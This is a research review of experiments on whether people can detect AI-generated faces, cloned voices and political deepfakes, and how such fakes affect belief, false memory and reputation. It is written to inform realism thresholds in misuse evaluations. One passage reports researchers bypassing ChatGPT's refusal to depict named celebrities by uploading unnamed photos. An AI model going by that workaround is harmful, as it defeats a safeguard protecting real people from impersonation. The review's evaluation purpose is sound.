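Nightingale and Farid (2022) later tested generated faces in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, using StyleGAN2, which produces portraits of people who don't exist. The title is slightly stronger than the summary in Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces say researchers*, which describes the faces as "nearly indistinguishable" from photographs. Other researchers have found that people sometimes judge generated faces to be real more often than they judge actual photographs to be real, an effect known as AI hyperrealism. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* suggests that this happens because generated faces look more average and more familiar than real ones.

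StyleGAN2's faces suit fake social media profiles but can't be used to impersonate a real person, and its users generally couldn't specify a face's gender or background. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, instead used ChatGPT, which lets users direct the picture and can depict a particular person.

Kramer and colleagues first tested faces of invented people. For each of 96 real portraits, they had ChatGPT generate a new face with similar lighting, background, gender and ethnicity, then adjusted its colour, brightness, contrast and blur in GIMP to match the portrait. The 110 viewers were right 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and their sensitivity (d′) was −0.50. The researchers estimate that viewers called 80% of the generated faces real, compared with 62% of the photographs.

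A negative d′ means that viewers reacted differently to real and fake images but drew the wrong conclusion from the difference. They might have done rather well if someone had told them halfway through that the more convincing faces were the fakes.

The researchers then generated pictures of 100 celebrities, mostly Hollywood actors. ChatGPT refused requests that named them, so the team uploaded photographs without names and asked for the same person in a different pose. ChatGPT still sometimes refused, including for Tom Hanks, and the team replaced those celebrities with others. This time 115 viewers were right 52% of the time, with a d′ of 0.10 that was not significantly above zero. They judged 68% of the generated pictures and 70% of the photographs to be real.

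In this experiment, familiarity with a celebrity made viewers more likely to accept genuine photographs but slightly worse at spotting fakes. They flagged an estimated 34% of the generated pictures of the least familiar celebrities and 29% of those of the most familiar. Nobody in the experiment judged pictures of a relative, and knowing an actor from films may be quite different from knowing one's own brother.

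When another 127 viewers saw each picture between two photographs labelled as real, accuracy rose to 58%, mostly because they caught more fakes. A further 120 viewers saw three unlabelled pictures and had to say which one, if any, was generated. They were right 41% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A journalist who compares a suspicious picture with others of the same politician therefore has a better chance of judging it correctly than someone scrolling past it, although 58% accuracy is still low.

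### When people can tell

A much larger experiment suggests the opposite. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 people between August 2025 and January 2026. Each person judged 20 portraits from a pool of 70 photographs, 70 pictures from ChatGPT and 70 from Google's Imagen 3. Average accuracy was 85.2%, and half the participants scored 90% or more. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), which reanalyses the data, reports accuracy of 88.9% for the Imagen pictures and 80.4% for the ChatGPT ones.

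Viewers identified about 80% of ChatGPT's faces as fake in one experiment and 20% in another, although both teams took their real portraits from the same collection of Flickr photographs. Differences between the generators may explain part of the gap. Kim and Kim used ChatGPT's native image generation, whereas Kramer and colleagues describe ChatGPT as passing requests to an older kind of model, DALL·E. Kim and Kim's participants also had four practice trials with feedback, and they may have been more motivated than average, because they had found a public quiz online and received a score at the end.

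I suspect the manual adjustments mattered too. Texture and a painting-like appearance were among the clues Kim and Kim's participants mentioned most often, and both were associated with higher accuracy among people on phones. Kramer and colleagues changed the blur, contrast and colour of every generated face, which could have hidden these clues. They did this to make the comparison fair, but a forger could make the same changes. If this explanation is right, an evaluator who tests only raw output will underestimate p, because a little ordinary editing makes some detectable fakes convincing. This would be easy to check by showing people the same faces before and after adjustment.

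The selection of test images also affects what an experiment can show. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports that 165 users of a web quiz were 54% accurate, taking 7.3 seconds per picture on average. The quiz consisted of 120 difficult cases, with carefully curated pictures from Midjourney. A forger can also make twenty pictures and use the best one, so a curated set is a reasonable way to test whether a model can produce a passing fake at all, but a poor way to estimate the share of outputs that pass.

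Results also depend on who is looking and on what device. Kim and Kim's participants did 3.65 percentage points better on computers than on phones. Among phone users, accuracy fell by about 0.6 points per year of age, or roughly 24 points between ages 25 and 65. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports better performance after training on a set of 47 photographs and 50 generated images, so at least some people can be taught the skill. A test of forged insurance claims should therefore use claims handlers with their normal training and any detection software their employer uses.

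These results will quickly become outdated. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a paper about synthetic legal evidence, cites a 2025 experiment by Högemann and colleagues in which detection fell substantially for pictures from more advanced generators. None of the still-image experiments described here used OpenAI's 2026 ChatGPT Images models. The LTX clips in *DF26* are newer, but they are videos, and they started from the first frames of genuine footage, which was an advantage.

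There is also very little research on images edited by models. One exception, *Human perception of AI-generated post-treatment orthodontic facial images*, reports that 63.2% of participants took AI-enhanced pictures of patients' smiles for real ones. Participants also rated the enhanced smiles as more attractive than real results, with averages of 69.2 and 53.9. Improving somebody's teeth is closer to Nightingale's airbrushing than to forging a receipt or digitally undressing a classmate, so these results are weak evidence about the edits that worry regulators.

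### Whose voice, and is it human?

In an early experiment with voices, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, played real and synthetic speech in English and Mandarin to 529 people, who spotted the fakes 73% of the time. Playing them examples first helped only slightly. The experiment used only one speaker in each language.

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 speakers with ElevenLabs' instant cloning service, making each clone from only two of the speaker's recordings. They asked separately whether a voice belongs to a given person and whether it is human, two questions an evaluator might easily confuse.

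Researchers played 304 listeners pairs of clips in which the voices said different things, and asked whether the same person was speaking, without mentioning AI. The typical listener answered "same" every time when both clips were genuine recordings of one speaker, and 83% of the time when one clip was a clone. For two different people with similar voices, the figure was 11%, so listeners weren't simply answering "same" to everything.

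Another 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, so about 39% of the clones passed as human. These averages give a d′ of about 0.7, in the same range as for Nightingale's hand-edited photographs.

The same clones therefore look dangerous or mediocre depending on which question listeners are asked. The question about identity is closer to the harm criterion for a scam call in a relative's voice, because a frightened father is wondering whether the caller is his daughter and probably not whether the voice is synthetic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the figure of about 80% as a sign of greater impersonation risk. But the listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study compared strangers' voices in clips averaging about five seconds, whereas a father has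 heard his daughter speak for years.

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), a newer and larger study, found clones less convincing. It collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on recordings of 100 public figures. In 41% of responses, listeners decided that a clone and a real recording of the same speaker came from different people, so the clones passed 59% of the time. The two experiments used different speakers and stimuli, so it is hard to say why the rates differ, and neither can serve as a general pass rate for cloned voices.

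Tang and Groh also compared listeners with software that measures speaker similarity. One program had a 12% error rate in recognising speakers, yet it agreed with human judgments as closely as programs with error rates below 2% did. Software that recognises speakers more accurately is evidently not better at predicting what people will hear, which is another reason not to use similarity scores in place of listeners.

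### The same cloning service, two results

Lavan and colleagues also used ElevenLabs' instant cloning, but their listeners could barely tell the clones from human voices. They heard 40 people and 40 clones reading single sentences, and labelled 58% of the clones and 62% of the people as human. Their d′ of 0.10 is far below the figure of about 0.7 in Barrington and colleagues' experiment.

Lavan and colleagues gave the software about four minutes of speech per person, which may have produced better clones. They also chose human recordings without reading mistakes and removed background noise and breaths from every recording, human or cloned. This cleaning removes clues that can help listeners recognize a human voice. In Barrington and colleagues' experiment, the six recordings that every listener identified correctly were all real, and they contained audible background noise, mouth clicks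 and hesitations such as "um".

The cleaned recordings are a fair test of whether listeners can detect a fake announcement or advert, because the forger can remove blemishes and listeners expect polished speech. They are less suitable for testing fake telephone calls, because a genuine caller would cough and lose track of what she was saying.

The same experiments show that a pass rate depends on what else people hear. Lavan and colleagues also tested synthetic voices designed from a description instead of cloned from a person. Listeners labelled 81% of the human voices as human when they were mixed with these designed voices, 62% when the same recordings were mixed with clones, and 72% when all three kinds were mixed together. Clones passed 70% of the time in the three-way mix, compared with 58% when listeners heard only clones and human voices. A developer could therefore raise its clones'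 pass rate, by 12 points in this case, by adding less convincing fakes to the test.

The paper's numbers for the designed voices need some caution because the reported d′ of 2.93 is hard to reconcile with the percentages. In the mixed set, listeners labelled 39% of the designed voices and 72% of the real ones as human, which implies a d′ of roughly 0.9, while 2.93 would mean near-perfect discrimination. The figures for clones don't have this problem.

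People who are good at spotting fake faces may not be useful on a panel that judges voices. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* compares the two skills and finds no single ability behind both. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports that native speakers were better at detecting fake voices in a large game-based study, older people did worse, and experience with information technology made no difference.

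### A synthetic voice against a human mimic

Hardly any of these experiments compare a model with what a person could do without it. One exception is *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022), which reports five experiments with 2,215 participants in all. The experiments were preregistered, meaning the researchers published their plans before collecting data. The material was mainly speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, half of them real and half invented.

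In one experiment, 302 people watched real videos of presidents and fakes in which software had matched a president's lips to words he never said. A voice actor had recorded the sound for some of the fakes, and a text-to-speech program trained on the presidents' voices had produced it for the others. Viewers correctly identified 86% of the comparable real videos, 83% of the fakes with the actor's voice and 72% of the fakes with the synthetic voice.

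The synthetic voice raised the pass rate to 28%, from 17% with a human mimic. This is one of the few direct measurements of uplift in realism for any kind of fake. But when Groh and colleagues compared the 16 pairs of fakes individually, the synthetic version was significantly harder to detect in only five.

How far this result applies to other mimics depends on the actor's skill, and a top impressionist might have done better than the software. The pictures were also AI-made in both cases, so a viewer could reject a fake because of its mouth movements without noticing the voice. It is also much easier to find a mimic for Trump or Biden than for a stranger's daughter.

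In another experiment, the actor re-voiced real speeches word for word, and 206 people judged whether they were hearing the politician or an actor. They took him for the politician about 15% of the time when they heard only the sound, and about 25% of the time when it accompanied the genuine footage. So a realistic component can make a crude one more believable. This isn't quite an easy way to make a fake, though, since the footage matched the sound only because the actor was repeating what the politician had really said.

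In all the studies described so far, researchers had asked people to judge voices or look for fakes, which makes people more alert. Groh and colleagues therefore showed videos, clips and transcripts to 200 people and simply asked what came to mind. Participants mentioned suspecting a fake for 32.4% of the fake videos and 6% of the real ones. With sound alone, they did so for 13.0% of the synthetic recordings and 8.6% of the real ones. The other 87% of synthetic recordings did not necessarily fool people, since someone can have doubts without writing them down. Still, forced-choice tests probably underestimate how often synthetic speech would pass as real to somebody half-listening to the radio.

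Laboratory tests also contain far more fakes than people see in ordinary life. In an experiment with 1,006 people, Groh and colleagues made either 20% or 80% of the speeches fake without telling participants which. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Participants called fewer speeches fake when 80% were fake than when 20% were, perhaps because they didn't expect so many fakes. This is some weak evidence that the artificial mix in these tests doesn't distort accuracy much, although even 20% is far more than most people see in a day's news.

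### Short clips and telephone lines

A scammer may not need a clone that would fool someone listening carefully through headphones, because calls can be short and the sound poor. The evidence on short clips partly supports this. Barrington and colleagues found that listeners were better at telling clones from real voices when clips were longer and when the speech was unscripted. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 56.7% for scripted speech, 76.7% for unscripted speech and 83.3% for clips that contained both. Unscripted clips also tended to be longer, and the follow-up was too small to separate the effect of length from that of unscripted speech.

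They suggest that someone who suspects a fraudulent call should keep the caller talking and ask open-ended questions. This is sensible advice, but it may help more in judging whether the caller is human than in judging who the caller is. In the identity experiment, longer clips made people more likely to answer "same person". That result pools clones with genuine pairs, so it doesn't show that a long call makes a clone more convincing, but it also gives no reason to think that a long call helps people detect one.

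Telephone sound is harder to assess because neither Barrington and colleagues nor Lavan and colleagues tested it. They played recordings at about 44,000 and 22,000 samples a second, respectively, while a traditional phone line carries 8,000. The best available hint comes from a test of software in *SONAR* (2025). A program for detecting fake speech had an error rate of about 6% on recordings with 16,000 samples a second, and this rose steadily to about 50%, no better than guessing, at 4,000. Retraining the program on recordings of matching quality restored most of its accuracy.

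People don't listen the way that program does, and 4,000 samples a second is well below telephone quality. Still, a phone line probably lowers the quality a clone needs, because narrowing the sound's frequency range removes information that might give the clone away. It also removes information from a genuine relative's voice, and some people might respond by doubting everyone. To test this, researchers would have to send both clones and real voices through a telephone connection and compare false-alarm rates as well as pass rates.

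Context could matter more than clip length or sound quality. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of synthetic voices in scam calls, points out that most listening tests use short clips of neutral or scripted sentences. A person who hears that his son is in a police cell has less attention to spare for judging whether the voice is fake than a person who hears "The rainbow is a division of white light."

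### Pass rates and thresholds

The table gives the main forced-choice results. Values of d′ marked "about" come from the average percentages, so they are rougher than the others.

| Experiment | Fakes called real | Genuine items called real | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightingale and colleagues: hand-edited scenes, web photographs | 40% | 72% | 0.80 |
| Nightingale and colleagues: hand-edited scenes, own photographs | 35% | 58% | 0.56 |
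| Kramer and colleagues: invented faces | 80% | 62% | −0.50 |
| Kramer and colleagues: celebrities | 68% | 70% | 0.10 |
| Kim and Kim: portraits | 15% | 86% | about 2.1 |
| Barrington and colleagues: cloned voices | 39% | 67% | about 0.7 |
| Lavan and colleagues: cloned voices | 58% | 62% | 0.10 |
| Groh and colleagues: lip-synced video, voice actor | 17% | 86% | about 2.0 |
| Groh and colleagues: lip-synced video, synthetic voice | 28% | 86% | about 1.7 |

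A developer that required safeguards once half of its fakes passed would have to act on the results for the celebrity pictures and for Lavan and colleagues' clones. It would have to act on Barrington and colleagues' clones if listeners were asked whose voice they heard, but not if they were asked whether the voice was human. A forced-choice test with the right question and audience can therefore establish that a model meets a realism criterion. The celebrity pictures and the cleaned-up voices meet one for ordinary people quickly judging a head shot or a single sentence.

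Subtracting the 40% for hand-edited scenes from the 68% for generated celebrities does not measure uplift, because the subjects, the viewers and the difficulty of the fakes all differ. Only the two rows in the table from Groh and colleagues come from a single experiment that varied how people made the fake.

Most of the other experiments include no crude fakes except as attention checks, so a high pass rate for a lifelike fake doesn't show that a cruder one would have failed to deceive people. Tests of this kind also can't measure the effect of some simple fakes, such as a genuine photograph of a riot abroad with a false caption. The correct answer would be "real", so a viewer who believed the caption would be scored as accurate.

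A fake that passes as real also does not necessarily leave anyone worse off. A viewer may believe that a fake speech is genuine and still vote as she would have anyway. Experiments on belief and reputation test for such effects. A high d′ does not rule out harm either. If viewers flagged 98% of a model's crude nude composites and only 2% of genuine photographs, d′ would be about 4, but the composites could still humiliate the girl in them.

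## Experiments comparing deepfakes, cheap fakes and plain text

Researchers have tested whether fakes change what people believe by presenting roughly the same false claim in different forms. Some participants read the claim, while others hear it in a recording or watch a cheap fake or a deepfake. If realism makes people easier to deceive, the deepfake should have a larger effect than the text.

These experiments measure several outcomes that are easy to confuse. Credibility is how accurate or authentic people say an item is. A misperception is a false belief they hold afterwards, and a false memory is a report of remembering something that never happened. Many experiments also measure people's opinions of the politician in the fake after they have seen or heard it.

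### A scandal about Elizabeth Warren

The largest of these experiments tested about 5,700 Americans in autumn 2020. Barari, Lucas and Munger (*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, 2025) made new deepfakes for it with industry partners and a professional actor. Participants saw a social media feed that mixed real stories about the Democratic primary with a fake scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren (Gaskell, *Are Deepfakes More Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation?*). The video deceived 42% of viewers, the audio 44% of listeners and the text 42% of readers.

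Seeing and hearing Warren therefore did not measurably increase the deception. Video could still deceive slightly more people than text. If 900 people saw each format, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two would run from about −4.6 to 4.6 percentage points. The deepfakes lowered people's opinion of Warren slightly more than the other fakes did, but no more than ordinary attack adverts did.

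The claim may matter more than the format. The same participants later tried to pick out deepfakes from a set of news videos. 21% recognised a deepfake of Hillary Clinton making a routine statement, while 89% recognised one of Donald Trump announcing his resignation. The two fakes may have differed in quality, but viewers also had good reason to doubt the resignation even if they noticed no flaws in the video.

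### The same claim in three kinds of video

A typed headline is a poor stand-in for ordinary editing tools when testing the effect of deepfakes, because a forger without a generative model can still splice audio or put a new caption on a real video. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) made the more useful comparison in *Beyond Credibility*. In spring 2023, they showed each of 802 Austrians one of four Facebook posts about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. All four used an interview in which she talked about Christian values in Europe.

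One group saw the interview with an accurate caption. A second saw it with a caption claiming that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine. The cheap fake had the same false caption, plus audio from other interviews in which she had said that Christian refugees were welcome. For the deepfake, the researchers used the Reface app to move her lips and hired a voice imitator to say that Christian refugees were "particularly welcome".

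The table gives average answers on scales from 1 to 7. A high score in the middle column means people believed the false claim that she wants to give Christian refugees preference, and one in the last column means they thought well of her integrity.

| Version | Credibility | Belief in the false claim | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine video, accurate caption | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Genuine video, false caption | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
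| Cheap fake | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake | 2.73 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

The paper gives the deepfake's credibility as 2.37, but all three confidence intervals it reports for the differences between the deepfake and the other videos imply 2.73, so the last two digits were probably swapped.

People found the deepfake significantly less credible than any other version, but it still changed their beliefs. Belief in the false claim was 0.54 points higher after the deepfake and 0.78 points higher after the cheap fake than after the genuine video with an accurate caption (0.30 and 0.44 standard deviations). The difference between the two fakes was not significant. This is good evidence that a splice can mislead people about as well as an app-made deepfake, at least when the splice contains the politician's own voice.

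The experiment doesn't show that the deepfake damaged von der Leyen's reputation more than the cheap fake did. Only the deepfake lowered her integrity rating significantly, by 0.30 standard deviations, but her average rating was only 0.21 points higher with the cheap fake than with the deepfake. Judging by the intervals that Weikmann and colleagues report for similar comparisons, the interval for this difference would run from about −0.25 to 0.67, which includes zero.

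The experiment is also a weak test of realism. A human mimic voiced the deepfake, while the cheap fake used von der Leyen's real voice, so the cheap fake's voice was more realistic. Weikmann and colleagues acknowledge that the imitator may have made the deepfake less credible and that a better one might have had a larger effect. They also measured belief in the main claim with a single question, similar to an earlier one about what the post had said, so some participants may have been recalling the video rather than reporting their beliefs.

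*Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation* (Hameleers, 2024) similarly found, in two experiments, that political cheap fakes and deepfakes were no more credible than the same disinformation in text. It also found that deepfakes were less credible than cheap fakes with a similar anti-immigration message. This second finding is weaker because one experiment tested cheap fakes and the other tested deepfakes, so the comparison seems to involve separate samples.

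### Real footage and other people's approval

A genuine video with a false caption is as realistic as a video can be, so researchers can use one to study realism without waiting for better generators. The von der Leyen interview, with a caption claiming something she never said, was the most credible of the three misleading posts, but it didn't change people's beliefs significantly.

*How persuasive are political cheapfakes disseminated via social media?* (2025) reports two experiments on out-of-context material, with 874 and 733 participants. Edited videos were no more credible than text or still images. Disinformation could lower support for the politician it attacked, but video didn't increase the effect. Cheap fakes could mislead people when other users had endorsed them, which suggests that a forger may gain more from faking approving comments than from making better images.

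The subject of a false story also affects whether visuals make it more credible. Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, gave 982 Americans false stories about the disappearance of flight MH370 and the Russian invasion of Ukraine, as text, as AI-generated still images or with real videos taken out of context. Visual disinformation had no general advantage over text. The out-of-context video was more credible only for Ukraine, perhaps because people have seen so much war footage that another clip seems plausible.

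The experiments haven't tested lifelike fakes of a false event or statement well. Recaptioned footage is perfectly realistic, but it usually doesn't show the false event. The deepfakes in these studies showed a politician making the false statement but often looked or sounded wrong. A good generator could make fakes without either weakness. If such fakes deceive many more people than splices do, a threshold based on realism would make sense for political deception. None of the experiments above gives a reliable estimate of the difference.

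### Homemade deepfakes in Ireland

One small experiment found signs that better fakes have larger effects. Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025), in *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, asked a first-year undergraduate to make political deepfakes quickly with tools he could find online. They then tested 443 people on invented but plausible scandals about two Irish politicians, Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald.

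In *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, Hedrih (2025) reports that 6% of participants falsely remembered the event after reading about it, compared with 14% after an audio or video fake and 25% after a better-looking deepfake made with a paid service. The gap between text and the paid deepfake seems to contradict Warren's study.

Murphy and colleagues conclude more cautiously that deepfakes could plant false memories but were "not consistently more effective than simple text". One reason for caution is that few people reported false memories. If the 443 participants were divided equally into four groups, about 7 people did so after text, 15 or 16 after an amateur fake and 28 after the paid one. The confidence interval for the gap between text and an amateur fake would then run from about zero to 16 percentage points, although the gap between text and the paid fake would be fairly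 clear.

The story may also explain part of the difference. Hedrih reports voting results for the paid version only for the Harris story. If there was no paid version of the McDonald story, the rise to 25% could be partly due to a more memorable scandal rather than a better fake.

A larger experiment at the same university, University College Cork, did not find the same gap. The Journal's *People who watched deepfakes of Irish politicians formed false memories* reports that more than 2,000 people saw real stories mixed with a fake one, in which Harris, McDonald or Micheál Martin said something damaging about housing. About 23% falsely remembered the fake story after seeing the deepfake, and 22% after reading the text. If half the participants saw each format, the deepfake's true advantage was probably below 5 percentage points.

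The two Irish experiments found similar rates of false memories for deepfakes, 23% in one and 25% for the paid version in the other. The rates for text differed much more, at 6% in the first experiment and 22% in the second. The second set of stories may have been easier to misremember because Irish politicians give so many interviews about housing. A developer who compared its model with text would find a large uplift in the first experiment and almost none in the second, even though the deepfakes performed about equally well in both.

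The voting results vary even more. Hedrih reports that the paid deepfake reduced people's desire to vote for Harris by 23% and the audio version by 31%, while the fakes about McDonald had no effect. Murphy and colleagues themselves put the largest reduction at 20%, so the exact figures are uncertain. In the larger experiment, text reduced the intention to vote for the politician by 13% and the deepfake by only 4%, so a format that creates more false memories doesn't necessarily reduce voting intention more.

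Murphy and colleagues followed up with 300 people, a week after the first experiment according to Hedrih. Between 86% and 92% correctly identified the fake story from the earlier session, and the researchers found no lasting change in beliefs or memories. This is reassuring about the ethics of the experiment, because the researchers had told participants which stories were false. It doesn't show that the effects of deepfakes fade without such a debriefing, which people who see one on Facebook usually don't get.

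### Damage without belief

Several experiments suggest that credibility is not a good harm criterion for defamation, because a fake can hurt someone's reputation without being believed. Hameleers, van der Meer and Dobber (2024), in *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies*, tested deepfakes of a prominent Democratic politician on 1,187 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Viewers found a deepfake with plausible content much more credible than ones with implausible content, but the implausible ones did more damage to the politician's standing.

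This could happen even if nobody who rejected the video thought less of the politician. Suppose 60% of viewers believe a mild fake and lower their rating by half a point, while 20% believe an outrageous one and lower theirs by 2.5 points. If everyone else's rating stays the same, the average falls by 0.3 points for the mild fake and 0.5 for the outrageous one, so the less credible fake does more damage. The comparison also varies the message rather than the realism of the video, and an outrageous statement naturally does more harm if viewers believe it.

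People can also give a deepfake a low credibility score without having spotted the fake. Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025), in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, asked 601 people to write down their thoughts after watching one of three deepfakes of Nancy Pelosi. In the plausible one, she called for Republicans and Democrats to come closer together. People who distrusted this video mostly thought Pelosi was insincere, which suggests that many of them accepted the footage as real. With the implausible videos, in which she attacked her own party or praised its opponents, people also questioned the footage itself. An evaluator who assumed that every distrustful viewer had spotted the fake would underestimate p.

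Better evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers changed belief directly. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study by Hameleers, van der Meer, Tulin and Dobber of more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands. In the American deepfake, Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the people who had stormed the Capitol. In the Dutch one, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, gave an extreme anti-immigrant speech. Participants rated both as far less believable than genuine videos, but their opinions of the politicians still fell.

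Some participants also saw a fact-check immediately after the video. It made them even less likely to believe the footage but did not restore the politician's reputation. If the damage depended entirely on belief, the fact-check should have undone at least some of it. The correction may have affected mainly people who already had doubts, or the recovery may have been too small to detect. Still, this is much stronger evidence than a comparison of average ratings because the researchers decided who saw the fact-check. In the von der Leyen experiment, differences in credibility didn't explain the misperceptions either, but Weikmann and colleagues measured both at about the same time and call this evidence tentative.

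The damage was greatest among people who had supported the politician, partly because other people's opinions were already so low that they had little room to fall. The researchers questioned people again two and five days after the first session, and by then most of the effect had gone. Seeing the video twice increased the damage in the United States but didn't make the claim more believable. In a real campaign, people might see the same clip for weeks.

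A credibility test can misjudge which fakes are more harmful, which matters when setting a threshold. The Pelosi and Buma videos would have looked fairly harmless in such a test. An evaluator who cares about reputations should measure how viewers rate the person depicted, preferably some days after viewing, and should include a group that knows the video is fake.

### Realism, or just a picture?

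Most of these experiments vary more than realism. A deepfake has a face and a voice that a written story lacks, so even a large difference in their effects wouldn't show that the deepfake needed to be realistic. A crude composite or an unrelated photograph might have had the same effect as the deepfake.

In *Deepfake false memories*, Murphy and Flynn gave 682 people fake news as text, text with a photograph or text with a deepfake. Participants found the deepfakes convincing, but the deepfakes did not consistently produce more false memories than either alternative. Lero's *Deepfake videos prompt false memories of films in half of participants* reports that deepfake clips of invented film remakes and simple descriptions of them produced similar rates of false memory.

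Older research on doctored photographs gives the same reason for caution. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which doctored photographs led people to remember a childhood balloon ride that never happened. Later studies found that written stories could create false memories just as well as photographs, perhaps because readers had to imagine the scene. Weikmann and colleagues also cite work by Nash showing that even a badly doctored photograph can distort memory.

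The table sorts the main comparisons by what changed between the groups.

| Comparison | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Barari and colleagues: text, audio and deepfake | Whether people saw or heard Warren | 42%, 44% and 42% deceived |
| Murphy and Flynn: text, photograph and deepfake | Whether there was a picture or video | No consistent difference in false memories |
| Weikmann and colleagues: cheap fake and deepfake | Method, voice, wording and quality | Cheap fake more credible, no significant difference in belief or integrity |
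| Murphy and colleagues: amateur and paid deepfakes | Mainly quality, perhaps also the story | 14% and 25% false memories |
| *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies*: plausible and implausible deepfakes | What the politician said | Implausible ones less credible but more damaging |

Only the comparison of amateur and paid deepfakes in Ireland comes close to testing realism, but it is too small to support a threshold. Ching and colleagues reviewed 22 deepfake studies and found none that examined technical factors such as image quality, clear audio or visible flaws.

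Only six studies in their review compared deepfakes with anything else. Two found that deepfakes were no more likely than text to create false memories, two found that they were no more credible than text, and two found that they were more credible and vivid than text or text with photographs. These findings are not fully independent, because Murphy took part in both memory studies and Hameleers in both studies that found no advantage in credibility. Murphy and Ching also co-wrote the review.

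### Can these results set a threshold?

A developer could conclude from these results that safeguards against lifelike political videos might be unnecessary, because a more realistic model has little effect on p if a deepfake deceives no more people than a headline does. The evidence partly supports this argument for a known politician and a claim that people can absorb in a few seconds.

This argument, however, depends on using text as the baseline. In the Warren experiment, the lie was already presented as a news item, so it did not have to get past an editor. In real life, a newspaper might ignore an unsupported claim but report on a video that seems to prove it. People may also scroll past text. Gizmodo quotes David Rand, who worked on a comparison of persuasion by video and text, as warning that video may catch more people's attention in a newsfeed. Ching and colleagues mention one study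 in which people were more likely to share deepfakes than cheap fakes or audio. An experiment that shows every participant every version will not measure these effects on reach.

The deepfakes are also old, as the experiments on Warren, Pelosi and Buma date from 2020 and 2021. Voice actors supplied the speech for the Pelosi and Buma deepfakes. Better fakes could have larger effects, but not necessarily. In *Deepfaking the Past*, Soto-Sanfiel and Fu found that people judged written accounts to be more truthful than deepfakes of historical figures, and that memories of the deepfakes faded faster.

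Another weakness is that each experiment uses very few fakes. Weikmann and colleagues tested one deepfake and one cheap fake of one woman. Recruiting more Austrian participants would make the estimates for those two videos more precise but would reveal little about other deepfakes. The choice of target can matter a lot, since in Ireland the fakes hurt Harris but not McDonald. By contrast, Groh and colleagues used 32 speeches in their first detection experiment. Studies of belief and reputation need a similar range of material.

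A better experiment would add two groups to the factorial design described earlier, which uses crude and lifelike pictures, each made both by hand and by a model. One group would read the false claim as plain text, and the other would read it beside an unrelated photograph. Comparing them would show the effect of having any picture at all. Researchers would need dozens of different claims.

Misuse evaluations should also include fakes of people who aren't famous. Almost everyone in these experiments already had an opinion of Warren, Pelosi or Harris, and could use it to reject an unlikely statement. Parents at a school may know nothing about a new teacher except what they see in a clip. The nearest evidence is an experiment by Dan, cited by Weikmann and colleagues, in which a fictitious politician's reputation suffered whether people saw a cheap fake or a deepfake. Experiments on famous politicians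 can't show whether realism matters more for a stranger, because viewers have little else to go on, or less, because they have no reason to examine the video closely.

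## Surveys on sexual images that deceive no one

The fake videos of Pelosi and Buma hurt both politicians' reputations, and a fact-check did not repair the damage. A sexual fake may hurt its victim even if everyone knows from the start that it is fake. Researchers have studied such cases mainly by asking people to rate short descriptions of invented situations, called vignettes, and by surveying young people and victims.

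### Labelling a fake

In the main experiment of *Deepfake Privacy*, Kugler and Pace (2021) asked a representative sample of American adults to judge non-consensual deepfake videos. Respondents thought the pornographic ones extremely harmful and overwhelmingly wanted criminal penalties for the people who made them. Labelling the videos as fictional made the non-sexual ones seem substantially less wrongful, but not the pornographic ones.

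Respondents evidently noticed and understood the label, since it affected their judgments of the non-sexual videos. People seem to condemn a fake video of someone taking drugs largely because it misleads viewers about that person, and to condemn fake pornography for other reasons as well. However, if the labelled pornographic videos already scored near the top of the scale, the unlabelled ones had little room to score worse. A label also doesn't make a video look less realistic, so the experiment doesn't show how people would judge a composite that looks fake.

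In a follow-up study, people judged making and spreading deepfake pornography to be as harmful as spreading real intimate images without consent, and slightly more blameworthy. Kugler and Pace argue that American courts should treat bans on the two alike rather than rely on defamation law, which depends on a false claim about someone and gives victims less protection.

### When the person in the video is you

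In *Violation of my body*, Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked 315 American adults to imagine that somebody had used AI to make a video of them without their knowledge. The scenarios varied in what the video showed them doing (performing a sexual act, playing a sport or saying something), who made it (an intimate partner or a stranger) and why (harm, entertainment or sexual pleasure). Each person rated three of the 18 combinations on a five-point scale from "totally unacceptable" to "totally acceptable".

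At least 82% of respondents found making the sexual video somewhat or totally unacceptable, whoever made it and for whatever purpose. Only 32% objected when a partner made a video, for entertainment, of them playing a sport. With the other factors held constant, the odds of a more favourable rating were about 13 times as high for the sport as for the sexual act.

A video that nobody shares deceives no one, yet most respondents objected to it, even though they were told to assume that they didn't know it existed. Sexual content alone doesn't explain their objections. Of 154 people who rated a fake sexual video made secretly by a partner, none found it totally acceptable, but 116 found it totally acceptable for a couple to make genuine intimate images by agreement.

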